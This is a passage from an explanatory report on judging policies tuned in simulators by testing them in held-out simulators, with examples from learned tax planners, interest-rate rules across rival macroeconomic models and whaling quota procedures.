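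There is some evidence that the training method works. Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and their elasticity, which measures how strongly income responds when people keep more of each extra coin. The formula gives the right answer in a simpler economy where everyone makes a single decision, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the learned tax schedule matches it there to within statistical noise.

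The trading economy has no such answer. Zheng and colleagues describe a schedule with the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest in the brackets on either side. They consider the economies too complex to explain such schedules intuitively, so a tester can't easily trace the source of the gain and check whether it depends on an error.

### Tax policies meet unfamiliar taxpayers

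Zhao and colleagues trained planners on one kind of taxpayer and scored them on others. The original taxpayers have an η of 0.23. Three test groups have η values of 0.11, 0.19 and 0.27. Two others keep the original η but act more randomly, because the training bonus for unpredictable behaviour is 10 times the usual size in one group and 100 times in the other. The taxpayers in every group learn how to respond, so the test includes re-adaptation.

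Zhao and colleagues tested the learned policies alongside three others: no taxes, the 2018 US federal rates, and the Saez formula. The table gives average welfare with standard errors. The worst-case policy in the last row comes from their own method.

| Policy | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.23 (original) | η = 0.27 | 10× noise bonus | 100× noise bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 527 ± 2 | 427 ± 1 | 326 ± 1 | 162 ± 1 | 248 ± 2 | 112 ± 0 |
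| Federal rates | 637 ± 5 | 497 ± 2 | 335 ± 8 | 150 ± 2 | 270 ± 1 | 121 ± 0 |
| Saez formula | 597 ± 3 | 487 ± 4 | 381 ± 1 | 189 ± 1 | 265 ± 0 | 127 ± 0 |
| Learned on original taxpayers | 628 ± 5 | 515 ± 1 | 386 ± 2 | 123 ± 13 | 267 ± 0 | 129 ± 1 |
| Learned at η = 0.11 | 683 ± 7 | 506 ± 1 | 253 ± 5 | 140 ± 1 | 255 ± 2 | 129 ± 0 |
| Learned at η = 0.19 | 665 ± 9 | 543 ± 6 | 308 ± 17 | 82 ± 29 | 256 ± 3 | 131 ± 1 |
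| Learned at η = 0.27 | 603 ± 3 | 477 ± 1 | 339 ± 11 | 137 ± 10 | 266 ± 0 | 129 ± 0 |
| Learned with 10× noise bonus | 625 ± 10 | 501 ± 7 | 324 ± 2 | 121 ± 25 | 263 ± 0 | 128 ± 0 |
| Learned with 100× noise bonus | 636 ± 3 | 246 ± 33 | 104 ± 27 | 49 ± 10 | 251 ± 4 | 135 ± 1 |
| Worst-case policy | 646 ± 6 | 514 ± 12 | 375 ± 9 | 164 ± 9 | 266 ± 2 | 131 ± 2 |

On the simulated taxpayers it was trained on, the original learned policy scores 386, just ahead of the Saez formula at 381 and far ahead of federal rates at 335. When η falls to 0.11, its raw score rises to 628, but federal rates score 637. Both scores rise because workers who value extra coins more will work more under any tax. At η = 0.27, the learned policy scores 123, below federal rates, the Saez formula and even no taxes.

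With federal rates as the baseline, the retained gain of the original learned policy at η = 0.27 is

(123 − 150)/(189 − 150) = −27/39 = −0.69

Retained gain is (515 − 497)/(543 − 497) = 0.39 at η = 0.19 and (628 − 637)/(683 − 637) = −0.20 at η = 0.11. With the tenfold noise bonus, federal rates are the best policy in the table, so retained gain is undefined, but the learned policy's regret is only 3 points. The next table gives retained gain and regret for the original learned policy and the worst-case policy.

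| Taxpayers | Original policy: retained gain | Original policy: regret | Worst-case policy: retained gain | Worst-case policy: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.11 | −0.20 | 55 | 0.20 | 37 |
| η = 0.19 | 0.39 | 28 | 0.37 | 29 |
| η = 0.23 (original) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.78 | 11 |
| η = 0.27 | −0.69 | 66 | 0.36 | 25 |
| 10× noise bonus | Undefined | 3 | Undefined | 4 |
| 100× noise bonus | 0.57 | 6 | 0.71 | 4 |

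Carrying the standard errors through the formula gives these ratios uncertainties of about ±0.35 for the −0.69, ±0.17 for the −0.20 and ±0.06 for the 0.39. The original policy may therefore be no worse than federal rates at η = 0.11, but it clearly keeps part of its gain at η = 0.19.

The retained gain also depends on the baseline. With no taxes as the baseline, the retained gain at η = 0.11 is (628 − 527)/(683 − 527) = 0.65 instead of −0.20. Both numbers are correct, because the learned policy is much better than no taxes and about as good as federal rates. A tester who chose the baseline after seeing the table could report either a failure or a moderate success.

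### When poor training explains a low score

The −0.69 at η = 0.27 is weaker evidence than it appears that the original policy had specialized in the taxpayers it trained on. The native policy, which was trained at η = 0.27, scored only 137 there, also below the Saez formula and even below no taxes. Its regret was 52 points (189 − 137), so only 14 of the original policy's 66 points of regret (137 − 123) separate the two policies. With standard errors of 13 and 10, that difference could easily be chance.

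The training method seems to work badly at η = 0.27. The Saez formula shows that taxes can raise welfare in that economy, but the planner didn't find such taxes even when it trained there. The same problem appears on a smaller scale with the tenfold noise bonus, where the native policy scores 263 and federal rates score 270. But at η = 0.11, the native policy has the highest score in the column, 683. The original policy's regret of 55 there is therefore better evidence that it had adapted to its own taxpayers at the expense of others.

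Zhao and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment, a repeated game in which a planner and three other players each step back and forth along seven positions, and the rewards depend on where all four stand. When tested with strongly risk-averse players, a planner trained with them scored 358, while one trained with mildly risk-averse players scored 464. A native policy is therefore only what one round of training could find. The best known policy for a simulator may come from another row of the table, as the Saez formula does at η = 0.27.

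### Training against worst-case responses

Zhao and colleagues proposed training the planner against the most harmful responses that taxpayers might plausibly make. They illustrate the problem with a small game named after the economist Larry Samuelson. The first player chooses top or bottom, and the second chooses left or right. Top earns the first player 100 if the second goes left and 50 if the second goes right, while bottom earns 99 either way. The second player earns 100 by going left and 99 by going right. A first player who expects a perfectly rational opponent picks top for the extra point. If the opponent mistakenly goes right, it earns only one point less, but the first player earns 50 instead of 100.

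The responses in the tax version are near-equilibria, in which no taxpayer could gain more than a set amount by changing only their own behaviour. Zhao and colleagues prove that these include the responses of taxpayers whose preferences differ from the planner's assumptions by a limited amount. Finding the worst equilibrium is intractable in general, although they prove that a good approximation is feasible in games with a property called smoothness. For the tax economy they use a practical version without that guarantee:

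1. Each simulated taxpayer trains on the reward (λu − w)/(1 + λ), where u is the taxpayer's own utility and w is the welfare score. A small λ makes the taxpayer care more about harming the planner.
2. The program estimates how much utility the taxpayer gives up by behaving this way.
3. It adjusts λ to keep that sacrifice near a chosen limit.
4. The planner trains on the resulting behaviour, and the loop starts again.

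Zhao and colleagues say that the resulting policy performs "within standard error of top-1 on all agent types". Their own table doesn't support this. The claim roughly holds on the original taxpayers, where the worst-case policy scores 375 ± 9 and the best policy 386 ± 2. At η = 0.27 it scores 164 against 189 for the Saez formula, a gap of 2.8 times the combined standard error. At η = 0.11 it scores 646 against 683, a gap of four times the combined standard error. It also falls short at η = 0.19, by 29 points, and by 4 points on each of the noisier groups. (The claim does hold in the simpler game, for the version of the method that allowed larger sacrifices.)

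The worst-case policy still beat the original learned policy by 41 points at η = 0.27 and by 18 at η = 0.11. It scored 11 points lower on the original taxpayers, slightly more than the combined standard error of 9, and came within 2 points of the original policy on the remaining groups. Its lowest defined retained gain is 0.20, compared with −0.69 for the original policy. Zhao and colleagues report that the worst-case policy improves welfare by up to 15%, which matches its advantage over no taxes on the original taxpayers. On the other groups, that advantage ranges from 1% at η = 0.27 to 23% at η = 0.11.

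The way they selected runs weakens the comparison further. They trained nine models per method and dropped each method's six lowest-scoring evaluation runs, because some runs failed to stabilize. If nine runs differ only by chance, the best three average about one standard deviation above the true mean, so this rule favours methods with erratic results. It also makes the standard errors too small. For the worst-case method, they used scores at η = 0.27 to choose the nine models from 15 candidates and the sacrifice limit from five settings. The η = 0.27 column therefore isn't held out for the worst-case policy, which still scores below the Saez formula there.

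All the test groups also share one code base, which makes the experiment a weak form of hold-out. The map, the market, the form of the utility function and the learning algorithm are the same in every column, and only the value of η or the noise bonus changes. If a bug in the market code created some of the learned policy's gain, that part of the gain could appear in all six columns. None of the taxpayers can emigrate or hide income, so the test can't show what would happen if they could. Zhao and colleagues suggest future work on preparing policies for changes in the rules of the game.

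Even so, the test found a serious weakness. Increasing η from 0.23 to 0.27 makes an extra coin worth 17% less to a worker with 100 coins, and this change made the best policy in the table perform worse than having no taxes. Changing one parameter slightly is an easy test to run before looking for an independently built simulator.

### Finding out which simulator is wrong

When two simulators disagree about a policy, their scores can't show which is closer to reality. The tester can instead narrow the disagreement down to one behaviour and look for evidence about that behaviour alone:

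1. Record what people do in both simulators under the baseline and under the new policy, such as their hours, jobs, spending and reported income.
2. Find the earliest decision on which the two simulators diverge after the policy changes.
3. Replace one simulator's rule for that decision with the other's. If the gap in the policy's gain closes, that decision caused the disagreement.
4. Compare both simulators with outside evidence on that decision, for example tax records from before and after an earlier reform.

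For the surtax on welders, the simulators would first differ on how many welders change trades. The tester can then find out how many people left a trade the last time their take-home pay fell relative to other trades, and check which simulator's prediction is closer. This doesn't require knowing which simulator describes the whole economy better.

In Zhao and colleagues' test, the taxpayers differ in η, which nobody can observe directly. People with different values of η change their working hours by different amounts when their pay changes, so a tester can simulate a pay rise at η = 0.23 and η = 0.27 and compare the predicted changes in hours with those in a field experiment on pay. If the evidence can't distinguish the two values, the tester shouldn't rely on a policy that succeeds at only one of them.

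The simulated and real figures must measure the same thing. Zheng and colleagues used an ordinary regression to estimate the elasticity of income in their simulated economy and got about 0.87, but the Saez formula produced the most welfare when they set the elasticity to about 3. They attribute much of this mismatch to interactions between workers. For instance, when taxes rise on the most skilled builder, that worker buys less wood and stone, and the gatherers' incomes fall. A tester comparing the simulator with real tax records should run the same regression on both, which means using 0.87 as the simulator's figure. The 3 should not be compared with an estimate from tax records, because it is the setting that worked best in the formula rather than a measurement of behaviour.

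A simulator can predict some behaviours much better than others, as Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) show in *Economic World Model*. They trained simulated households on American survey data from 2014 to 2018 and compared them with records from 2020 to 2024. The simulated and observed distributions overlapped by 94.9% for household spending but only 78.0% for working hours. When household income fell, the model predicted a larger typical cut in spending than the survey recorded. Its predictions also implied that 7.0% of people worked no hours, compared with 24.1% in the survey. A tax policy whose gain depends on bringing people into work would therefore rely on one of the model's less accurate predictions.

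Mi and colleagues also compared their model's economic forecasts for 2020 to 2024 with those of a model based on Mark Gertler's theory of saving over the life cycle. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale and multiplied them by 100, so small values are close to percentages.

| Quantity | Error of Mi and colleagues' model | Error of the Gertler model |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.45 | 3.69 |
| Consumption | 7.27 | 30.23 |
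| Productive capital | 0.65 | 3.21 |
| Share of wealth held by older people | 110.16 | 40.46 |

If the two models disagreed about a sales tax, the consumption row would be a reason to prefer the newer one. For a tax on pensioners' savings, the last row would be a reason to prefer the Gertler model, though its error there is too large to trust it much. Neither row is decisive, because a good forecast is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of how people responded to a past reform.

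### Planners built on language models

Newer tax planners use language models to choose the rates, and often to simulate the taxpayers too. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers with personas such as a teacher or an entrepreneur, and with skills drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, simulated all the workers. A planner built on the same model proposed tax schedules and received the resulting welfare as feedback.

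With the seven federal tax brackets, the planner's schedule produced 93% more welfare than the current federal rates. A second schedule, which Karten and colleagues label Saez, produced 114% more than the federal rates. They found it by adjusting the planner's schedule, so it isn't an independent baseline, but it is a useful estimate of the best available policy. They scored all the schedules on workers played by the same Llama model.

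An appendix describes a "brain swap", in which different language models ran the simulation. The simulation reached 90.0% of the maximum welfare with the Llama model, 97.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 98.2% with GPT-4o. Karten and colleagues present this as a comparison of how well the models optimize. They don't report a held-out test, in which a finished schedule from the Llama workers is tried on workers played by another model. They list their reliance on a single model as a limitation.

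In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months, with a language model making the households' decisions about work and spending. Over the long run, their planner achieved a higher product of equality and productivity than federal rates, the Saez formula or no taxes. To check robustness, they built the planner on both Qwen-Max and GPT-4o. Both generally did well, apart from a slight drop for GPT-4o after month 100, which shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular planner. They didn't report changing the model that made the households' decisions, so the check doesn't test whether the tax policy works on households simulated by another model.

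*Economic World Model* has language-model planners try candidate tax policies in its simulator before choosing one. Compared with letting the language model choose directly, this raised simulated output in 2025 by 10.29% with simulated pandemic conditions and by 8.89% without them. Mi and colleagues also compared their simulator's response to government borrowing with that of the Gertler model and found that some short-run effects matched. That comparison uses a model with a different theory, as a held-out test should, but it checks the simulator's response to borrowing, not the tax policies the planners chose.

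The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run for *LLM Economist* and *TaxAgent*. A tester could freeze the tax schedule, have a language model from another company play the taxpayers, and let those taxpayers adjust for a few simulated years. Federal rates would be the baseline, and a planner trained on the new taxpayers would supply the native policy. Since language models from different companies often share errors, a population whose behaviour comes from tax records or economic theory would be a stronger second test.

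## Policy rules tried in rival models: interest rates and harvest quotas

Since the 1990s, economists who study central banks have run the kind of test that the tax planners lack. They choose the interest-rate rule that works best in one model of the economy, then score it in other models. These models are systems of equations rather than simulations of individuals, but they still contain an agent model, namely the equations for how households and firms respond to prices and interest rates.

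### A simple rule and its loss function

A simple rule sets the central bank's short-term interest rate, i, from a few numbers. A common form is

i = ρ·i₋₁ + (1 − ρ)(r* + π) + α(π − π*) + β·y

Here i₋₁ is last quarter's interest rate, r* is the normal interest rate after inflation, π is inflation and π* is the inflation target. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which output exceeds the level the economy can sustain. The optimizer chooses ρ, α and β.

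Suppose r* and π* are both 2%, inflation is 3%, the output gap is 1%, and α and β are both 0.5. If ρ is 0, the rule sets the interest rate at 6% straight away. If ρ is 1, it raises the rate by 1 point every quarter as long as inflation and the output gap stay at those levels. Economists call a rule with ρ = 1 a first-difference rule.

The score is a loss, so lower is better:

L = Var(π) + λ·Var(y)

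The weight λ sets how much the central bank cares about steady output compared with steady inflation. If inflation has a variance of 4 and the output gap a variance of 6, the loss is 10 when λ is 1 and 4 when λ is 0. Setting λ to 0 is called strict inflation targeting.

An unconstrained optimizer would pick rules that swing the interest rate wildly. Economists usually prevent this by adding interest-rate volatility to the loss. In *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998) instead cap the standard deviation of the rate's quarterly changes. They point out that central banks may dislike volatile rates, that volatile rules often call for rates below zero, and that a model's equations are unlikely to hold under policies much more volatile than those in the data used to fit it. The cap therefore also limits exploitation of the model's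 errors, because it keeps the optimizer closer to the conditions those data cover.

### The models and what they share

The published version of that study, Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999), tested rules in four models of the American economy. Levin, Wieland and Williams (2001), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, added a small fifth one. (The final version of the second study came out in 2003.)

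| Model | Builders | Spending equations | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrer–Moore | Jeffrey Fuhrer and George Moore | 1 | Inflation and output both change slowly |
| Federal Reserve Board | Board staff, including Williams | 17 | Inflation and output change fairly quickly |
| Monetary Studies Research | Athanasios Orphanides and Wieland | 5 | Inflation changes slowly, output quickly |
| Taylor's multicountry model | John Taylor | 10 | Inflation and output both change quickly |
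| Small textbook model | Standard equations with Michael Woodford's parameter values | 1 | Inflation and output can jump at once |

The models' origins have a good deal in common. Two of the three testers had helped build one of the models. The Fuhrer–Moore and Monetary Studies models use the same theory of wage contracts, and the Monetary Studies model has spending equations much like those in Taylor's. The four larger models all use American data, with sample periods that overlap between 1980 and 1986.

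All five models also share three assumptions. People have rational expectations, meaning they know the central bank's rule and forecast with the model's own equations. Prices or wages are sticky, meaning they adjust with a delay. Money is neutral in the long run, so the central bank cannot permanently raise output.

### Moving a rule from one model to another

In the 1999 study, a first-difference rule tuned to one of the four models came very close to the best attainable result in each of the other three. The 2001 study tested rules that respond to forecasts of inflation or output, and reports the loss each time a rule tuned to one model was used in another.

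Levin and colleagues tuned a rule to one model, solved each of the other models again under that rule, and computed the loss. Solving again also accounts for re-adaptation, because people in the models have rational expectations and adjust fully to the new rule. For each of the other models, they compared the loss with that of the best rule for that model that uses no forecasts and moves interest rates no more than the tuned rule does. This best rule serves as the native policy, although the percentages below, which are for λ = 1, measure excess loss and not retained gain.

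| Type of rule | Tuned to | Fuhrer–Moore | Federal Reserve Board | Monetary Studies | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to inflation and output | Fuhrer–Moore | – | 9 | 41 | 11 |
| | Federal Reserve Board | 9 | – | 5 | 0 |
| | Monetary Studies | 29 | −4 | – | 3 |
| | Taylor | 42 | 4 | 19 | – |
| Responds to inflation only | Fuhrer–Moore | – | No unique path | No unique path | No unique path |
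| | Federal Reserve Board | 109 | – | No unique path | 32 |
| | Monetary Studies | 35 | No unique path | – | 176 |
| | Taylor | 89 | 493 | 331 | – |

*Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models* (Levin and Williams, 2003) provides a benchmark for these figures. By a similar measure, the American economy's loss was about 125% higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s. Levin and Williams regard an excess loss of 25% or even 50% as satisfactory and one far above 100% as unacceptable.

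By that standard, every rule that responded to both inflation and output passed, with an average excess of 14%. (The −4 is possible because the comparison rule could not use forecasts.) Shared equations poorly predicted how well a rule would perform in another model. The rule tuned to the Fuhrer–Moore model did worst in the Monetary Studies model, which has the same theory of wages, because output behaves differently in the two models.

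For rules that respond to forecasts, the adapter must also specify which model supplies the forecasts. In the table, they come from the model in which the rule is tested. Levin and colleagues also had the central bank forecast with the model it had used to tune the rule. This raised the excess loss for the Monetary Studies rule in Taylor's model from 3% to 32%. It lowered the excess loss for the Fuhrer–Moore rule in the Monetary Studies model from 41% to 19%, so wrong forecasts can partly offset the harm from a badly chosen rule.

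### Long-range forecasts and the missing stable path

The entries marked "no unique path" are the worst failures in the table. In a model with rational expectations, a good rule allows only one path along which inflation and output stay bounded. A bad rule allows many, and rumours unrelated to real conditions can make the economy jump between them.

Self-fulfilling inflation is more likely when a central bank responds to long-range forecasts. Suppose the bank reacts only to inflation two years ahead, and people start to expect a burst of inflation that ends within a year. The two-year forecast barely moves, so the bank leaves its interest rate unchanged. Higher expected inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms, so people spend more, and inflation rises as they expected.

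For a rule that reacts to inflation one quarter ahead, the small textbook model gives an exact upper limit on α:

α < 2ρ + (1 + δ)(2 + 2ρ + σβ)/(σφ)

δ is the weight of expected inflation in today's inflation, φ is the effect of the output gap on inflation, and σ is the effect of the real interest rate on output. With the values Levin and colleagues used (0.99, 0.096 and 1.59), the limit is about 26 when ρ and β are both 0. It rises to 47 if β is 1, and to 54 if ρ is 1 and β is 0. These limits are far above any value a sensible central bank would choose. But if the rule reacts to quarterly inflation four quarters ahead, with ρ and β at 0, no value of α gives a unique path.

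Levin and colleagues then checked ten forecast-based rules that other economists had published or estimated. Only two gave a unique path in all five models. One rule, which reacted very strongly to a forecast almost four years ahead, failed in all five. Its designers had found it best among similar rules in a model of the British economy in which people look only at the past.

In another test, Levin and colleagues properly held out the small textbook model, tuning rules with fixed forecast horizons to the four larger models and scoring them in the small one. Rules that used the one-year inflation forecast and the current output gap had excess losses of 8% to 38% whenever λ was above 0. When the rules used a one-year forecast of the output gap instead, the small model had no unique path under any of the twelve.

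### Why extra parameters make a rule fragile

A rule can also respond to older values of inflation and output, to exchange rates, or to anything else the model contains. The 1999 study found that rules with more free parameters can be fitted closely to one model but "typically perform poorly in the other models".

In an invented example, spending in model A falls two quarters after interest rates rise. An optimizer that can use the interest rates of the past few quarters will find a rule that cuts rates again after two quarters, just as the effect arrives. In model B the effect takes six quarters, so the same rule cuts rates before the rise has affected spending. A rule with only three parameters cannot fit the two-quarter delay as precisely, so its performance drops less when the delay changes. In the notation of the optimizer's curse, each new parameter gives the search another way to raise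 the error e_A along with the true value.

More complex rules also bring little benefit in the model used to optimize them. Williams (1999), in *Simple Rules for Monetary Policy*, found that they gave only trivial improvements over three-parameter rules in the Federal Reserve's large model. A central bank that adopts a more complex rule therefore risks poor results if the model is wrong, for almost no gain even if it is right.

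The rules that respond only to inflation have fewer parameters than the others in the table above, but they did far worse, so parameter count is not enough to judge a rule. Because these rules don't respond directly to output, the optimizer had to steady output by choosing how far ahead the rule looks at inflation. At λ = 1 it chose 18 quarters in the Fuhrer–Moore model and 3 in Taylor's. A horizon fitted this closely to one model's delays is unlikely to suit a different model.

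### Rules outside the family

The good results in the first table all come from models that assume rational expectations. Thomas Sargent, in remarks that Levin and Williams cite, suggested that the comforting findings of 1999 might mainly reflect how similar the models were. This is a particular concern for first-difference rules, because much of their success depends on foresight that every model in the test assumes. In the four models, people who see a small rise in interest rates know that more rises will follow if inflation persists, so long-term rates go up at once and spending falls.

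Lawrence Christiano and Christopher Gust, who wrote the comment printed with the 1999 study, use a model without sticky prices. Interest rates matter in it because households cannot quickly move money into or out of the banks that lend to firms. The 2001 study notes that raising interest rates by more than the rise in inflation guarantees a unique path in the sticky-price models when the rule responds to current inflation, but does not guarantee one in this model. *Taylor Rules in a Limited Participation Model* concludes that the central bank should respond strongly to inflation and not at all to output, although responding to output was what made it safe to move rules between the sticky-price models.

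Backward-looking models are a harsher test. In a model by Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson, inflation depends on its own last four values, whose weights add up to 1, and on last quarter's output gap. Output depends on past interest rates, and expected future policy has no effect. A first-difference rule keeps raising rates until inflation and output come down, but the earlier rises take several quarters to work. By then the rate is much too high, a slump follows, and the rule overcorrects in the other direction, typically producing swings that grow without limit.

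Levin and Williams compared this model with the small textbook model, which is purely forward-looking, and a model by Fuhrer that combines rational expectations with strong habits in spending and slow-moving inflation. They added interest-rate volatility to the loss, with a weight of 0.5, instead of capping the volatility. The table shows the percentage by which each rule's loss exceeds that of the best policy of any form for each model. All the rules have three parameters.

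| Aim | Rule tuned to | Forward-looking | Mixed | Backward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady inflation and output (λ = 1) | Forward-looking | 4 | 48 | Unstable |
| | Mixed | 24 | 10 | 581 |
| | Backward-looking | 50 | 32 | 1 |
| | Average of all three | 26 | 15 | 12 |
| Steady inflation only (λ = 0) | Forward-looking | 6 | 832 | Unstable |
| | Mixed | 45 | 3 | Unstable |
| | Backward-looking | 270 | 131 | 2 |
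| | Average of all three | 127 | 61 | 38 |

Being simple did not make these rules robust. Levin and Williams also tried the fully optimal policy for each model, which is much more complex, and found essentially the same lack of robustness. Having fewer parameters helps when models differ in their delays, but it cannot help if the rule depends on foresight that people in the other model lack.

Under strict inflation targeting, no simple rule did well in all three models. Levin and Williams explain this with fault tolerance, an engineering concept that here means how slowly the loss grows as a parameter moves away from its best value. In all three models, fault tolerance is high for the response to inflation but low for the response to the output gap. In the backward-looking model, interest rates affect inflation only through output, so the best rule responds strongly to output. In the other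 two, expectations bring inflation down directly, and the best response to output is close to zero. When the central bank also cares about output, the best rules for the three models still differ, but moderate departures from them increase the loss much less.

The rule tuned to the average increases the loss by nearly equal amounts in the two models, from 1.9 to 4.3 in the forward-looking model and from 5.5 to 7.5 in the backward-looking one. The percentage increases, 127% and 38%, differ much more because the forward-looking model starts from a smaller loss.

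The Bank of Canada's *The Performance and Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules* covers twelve models of the Canadian economy from public and private institutions and finds no simple rule that performs well in all of them. Rules with strong interest-rate smoothing, the type that did well in 1999, are among those that can become unstable.

### Minimizing the average loss

If rules tuned to one model can fail so badly in another, a central bank can tune a rule to several models together. The usual method minimizes the average

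(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)/n

where each L is the loss in one model. This suits a central bank that thinks each model equally likely to be right. A bank with other views can weight the models accordingly.

The 2001 study did this for its five models and arrived at a benchmark rule. Under this rule, the central bank changes the interest rate each quarter by 0.4 times the gap between forecast inflation and the target, plus 0.4 times the output gap. At λ = 1, the rule's excess loss was between 0% and 20% in every model. Under strict inflation targeting, even the rule that minimized the average had an excess loss of 139% in the small textbook model.

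A model with large losses counts for more in such an average, and for even more if the aim is to minimize the highest loss. With λ = 1, Levin and Williams found that switching from the rule tuned to the average to the one with the lowest worst-case loss cut the loss in the mixed model from 22.5 to 21.5 but raised it in the backward-looking model from 12.7 to 21.5.

All the models in an average are training simulators, so a low average loss is not a held-out result. Levin and Williams therefore ran their averaged rules in five further models: the four from 1999 and a newer one by Rudebusch. They compare this to an out-of-sample forecasting test. With λ = 1, the averaged rule had a mean excess loss of 18% in the three models used for tuning and 37% in the five held-out models. The excess was lowest, at 5%, in Rudebusch's newer model, which closely resembles the backward-looking model used in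 tuning, and ranged from 29% to 52% in the other four. Under strict inflation targeting, the excess in the five held-out models ranged from 56% to 190%.

### From a few models to a data base

Until about 2010, economists had to obtain and reprogram their rivals' models for each such comparison. The Macroeconomic Model Data Base, which Wieland's group in Frankfurt set up, removes most of this work. It holds well over 100 models in a common format, and a user can impose the same interest-rate rule on any of them.

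In *Surprising Comparative Properties of Monetary Models* (2012), John Taylor and Volker Wieland compared Taylor's multicountry model with two newer, widely used models. An unexpected change in interest rates had similar effects in all three, but the best rules differed widely. Two simulators can therefore give similar results for one small policy change and still have different optimal policies. Rules that smoothed the interest rate and responded to output growth did not transfer well between models. Rules without smoothing that responded to the level of output were more robust, and tuning rules to the average loss across the models improved robustness further. The result on smoothing conflicts with that of the 1999 study, although all the models in both studies have rational expectations.

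The data base offers fewer independent tests than it has models, because many of them descend from the same few forward-looking models. If the errors of 100 models had an average correlation of 0.5, together they would provide about as much evidence as two independent models.

Models fitted to the same country's history can also share errors that come from the data. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reviews attempts to measure how strongly inflation responds to a weak or strong economy. The better a central bank stabilizes inflation, the weaker this response looks in the data, even if people's behaviour has not changed. Estimates of the central bank's rule have a related flaw, and estimating either the response or the rule requires assumptions about the other. Two teams that fit different theories to the same decades of American data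 could therefore err in the same direction when estimating how much lowering inflation would weaken the economy.

The survey also cites a study by Arturo Estrella and Fuhrer, which found that some recent forward-looking models were less stable across past changes in the Federal Reserve's behaviour than backward-looking models that fitted the data better. The Lucas critique would suggest the opposite. Given this evidence, a tester has no good reason to leave out backward-looking models as obsolete.

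*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) compares two ways of choosing a path for interest rates within a single model. One treats the best estimates of the model's parameters as true, while the other averages over all plausible values. In simulations, the median regret from relying on the best estimates was almost 8 times as high as from averaging when policy came as a surprise, and 3 times as high when the central bank announced it in advance. Averaging over parameters is an easy way to guard against overconfidence, but it cannot account for effects that the model's equations omit.

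### Rules found by machine learning

No published study appears to have tested an interest-rate rule found by reinforcement learning across the models in the data base. The closest is an October 2026 protocol, *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, in which Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal train a small language model to make policy decisions in six macroeconomic models. Each quarter, the language model reads the state of the economy and picks an action, such as a change in the interest rate. They plan to train it in one or more macroeconomic models and test it in models left out of training, but the published tables still have placeholders for these results.

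The planned test would be a fairly weak hold-out because all six models run on the same numerical software and some are closely related. One is a well-known model by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, and another is a close relative adapted to the pandemic, so training on one and testing on the other would be close to testing on a copy. The adapter is also harder to write because the available actions differ, with an interest rate in some models and a general "output stabilizer" in another.

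The loss function could also produce a misleading pass. Dubey and colleagues tried some actions by hand and found that cutting interest rates during a simulated recession raised the loss from 216 to 248, because the score covered too short a period to include most of the benefits. They warn that training a policy on such a score may produce one that does nothing. Doing nothing would carry over well to almost any other model, so the results should compare the policy with no action in each model, as planned in the protocol.

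### Harvest rules for fish and whales

For central banks these tests are research, and no bank has to pass one before it changes policy. Some fisheries managers do require simulated trials before they adopt a rule for setting quotas. They call the procedure management strategy evaluation, and it works as a loop:

1. An operating model, which stands in for the real sea, generates a population of fish or whales.
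2. The program simulates a survey of that population, with realistic errors.
3. The harvest rule sets a quota from the survey and the catch records, without access to the true numbers.
4. The simulated fleet takes its catch, the population grows or shrinks, and the loop repeats for decades.

Analysts usually sort the operating models into two groups. The reference set contains the scenarios they consider most plausible, and they use it to tune the rule and choose between candidates. The robustness set contains less likely but possible scenarios, such as a run of years with few young fish. A rule may do worse there, but it should not let the stock collapse. The reference set therefore serves as the training simulators, and the robustness set is held out only if nobody revises the rule after seeing how it did there.

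The International Whaling Commission developed its Revised Management Procedure in this way after agreeing in 1982 to a moratorium on commercial whaling. Five teams of scientists proposed competing rules, and the commission's Scientific Committee ran them through the same trials. It chose the rule by Justin Cooke, which needs only past catches and survey estimates of whale numbers. The rule sets the quota at zero if the stock appears to be below 54% of its pre-whaling size. Above that level, the quota rises with the stock, and less precise surveys lead to lower quotas.

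The trials typically covered 100 simulated years, with starting populations ranging from 5% to 99% of the original size. In some trials, the rule received survey estimates that were consistently too high, or catch records that left out half of the whales killed. In others, the number of whales the environment could support fell by half, or sudden disasters halved the population. The commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to set commercial quotas, because its members have not agreed on inspection and other conditions. Norway, which objected to the moratorium, has based its own minke whale quotas on the procedure.

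The five teams were independent, but the simulators were much less so. Most trials used closely related population models that ran in a common program, varying parameters and some behavioural rules but keeping most of the code and the underlying theory. An error in that theory could have favoured all five rules. Cooke's rule uses a much simpler internal model of the population than those in the trials, so it could not succeed merely because its assumptions matched the simulator's.

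Whaling trials need less variety than economic ones in one respect. Whales do not change their behaviour because a commission has adopted a new formula, so the trials need no theory of how whales form expectations, whereas many interest-rate rules failed because of their assumptions about expectations. Whaling fleets, however, may exceed their quotas or misreport their catches, and a trial covers this only if the analysts include it, as they did with the missing half of the catch records.

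## How well held-out simulators predict results with people

The tests on interest rates and whaling quotas compare models with one another, so they cannot show whether a held-out score predicts how people will respond. To find out, a researcher needs several policies, a held-out score for each, and results with real people for each. Research on dialogue systems comes closest, because paying a few hundred people to test a dialogue system costs much less than testing a tax policy on a country. But only one of the studies below has all three.

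### Simulated callers who answer when others stay silent

In an early cross-test of dialogue strategies, *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues trained strategies for booking a flight by telephone. The system has to find out the caller's departure point, destination, date and time. In each turn it can ask for an item, confirm it explicitly ("Did you say London?"), confirm it implicitly by mentioning it in passing ("Flying to London"), or leave it alone.

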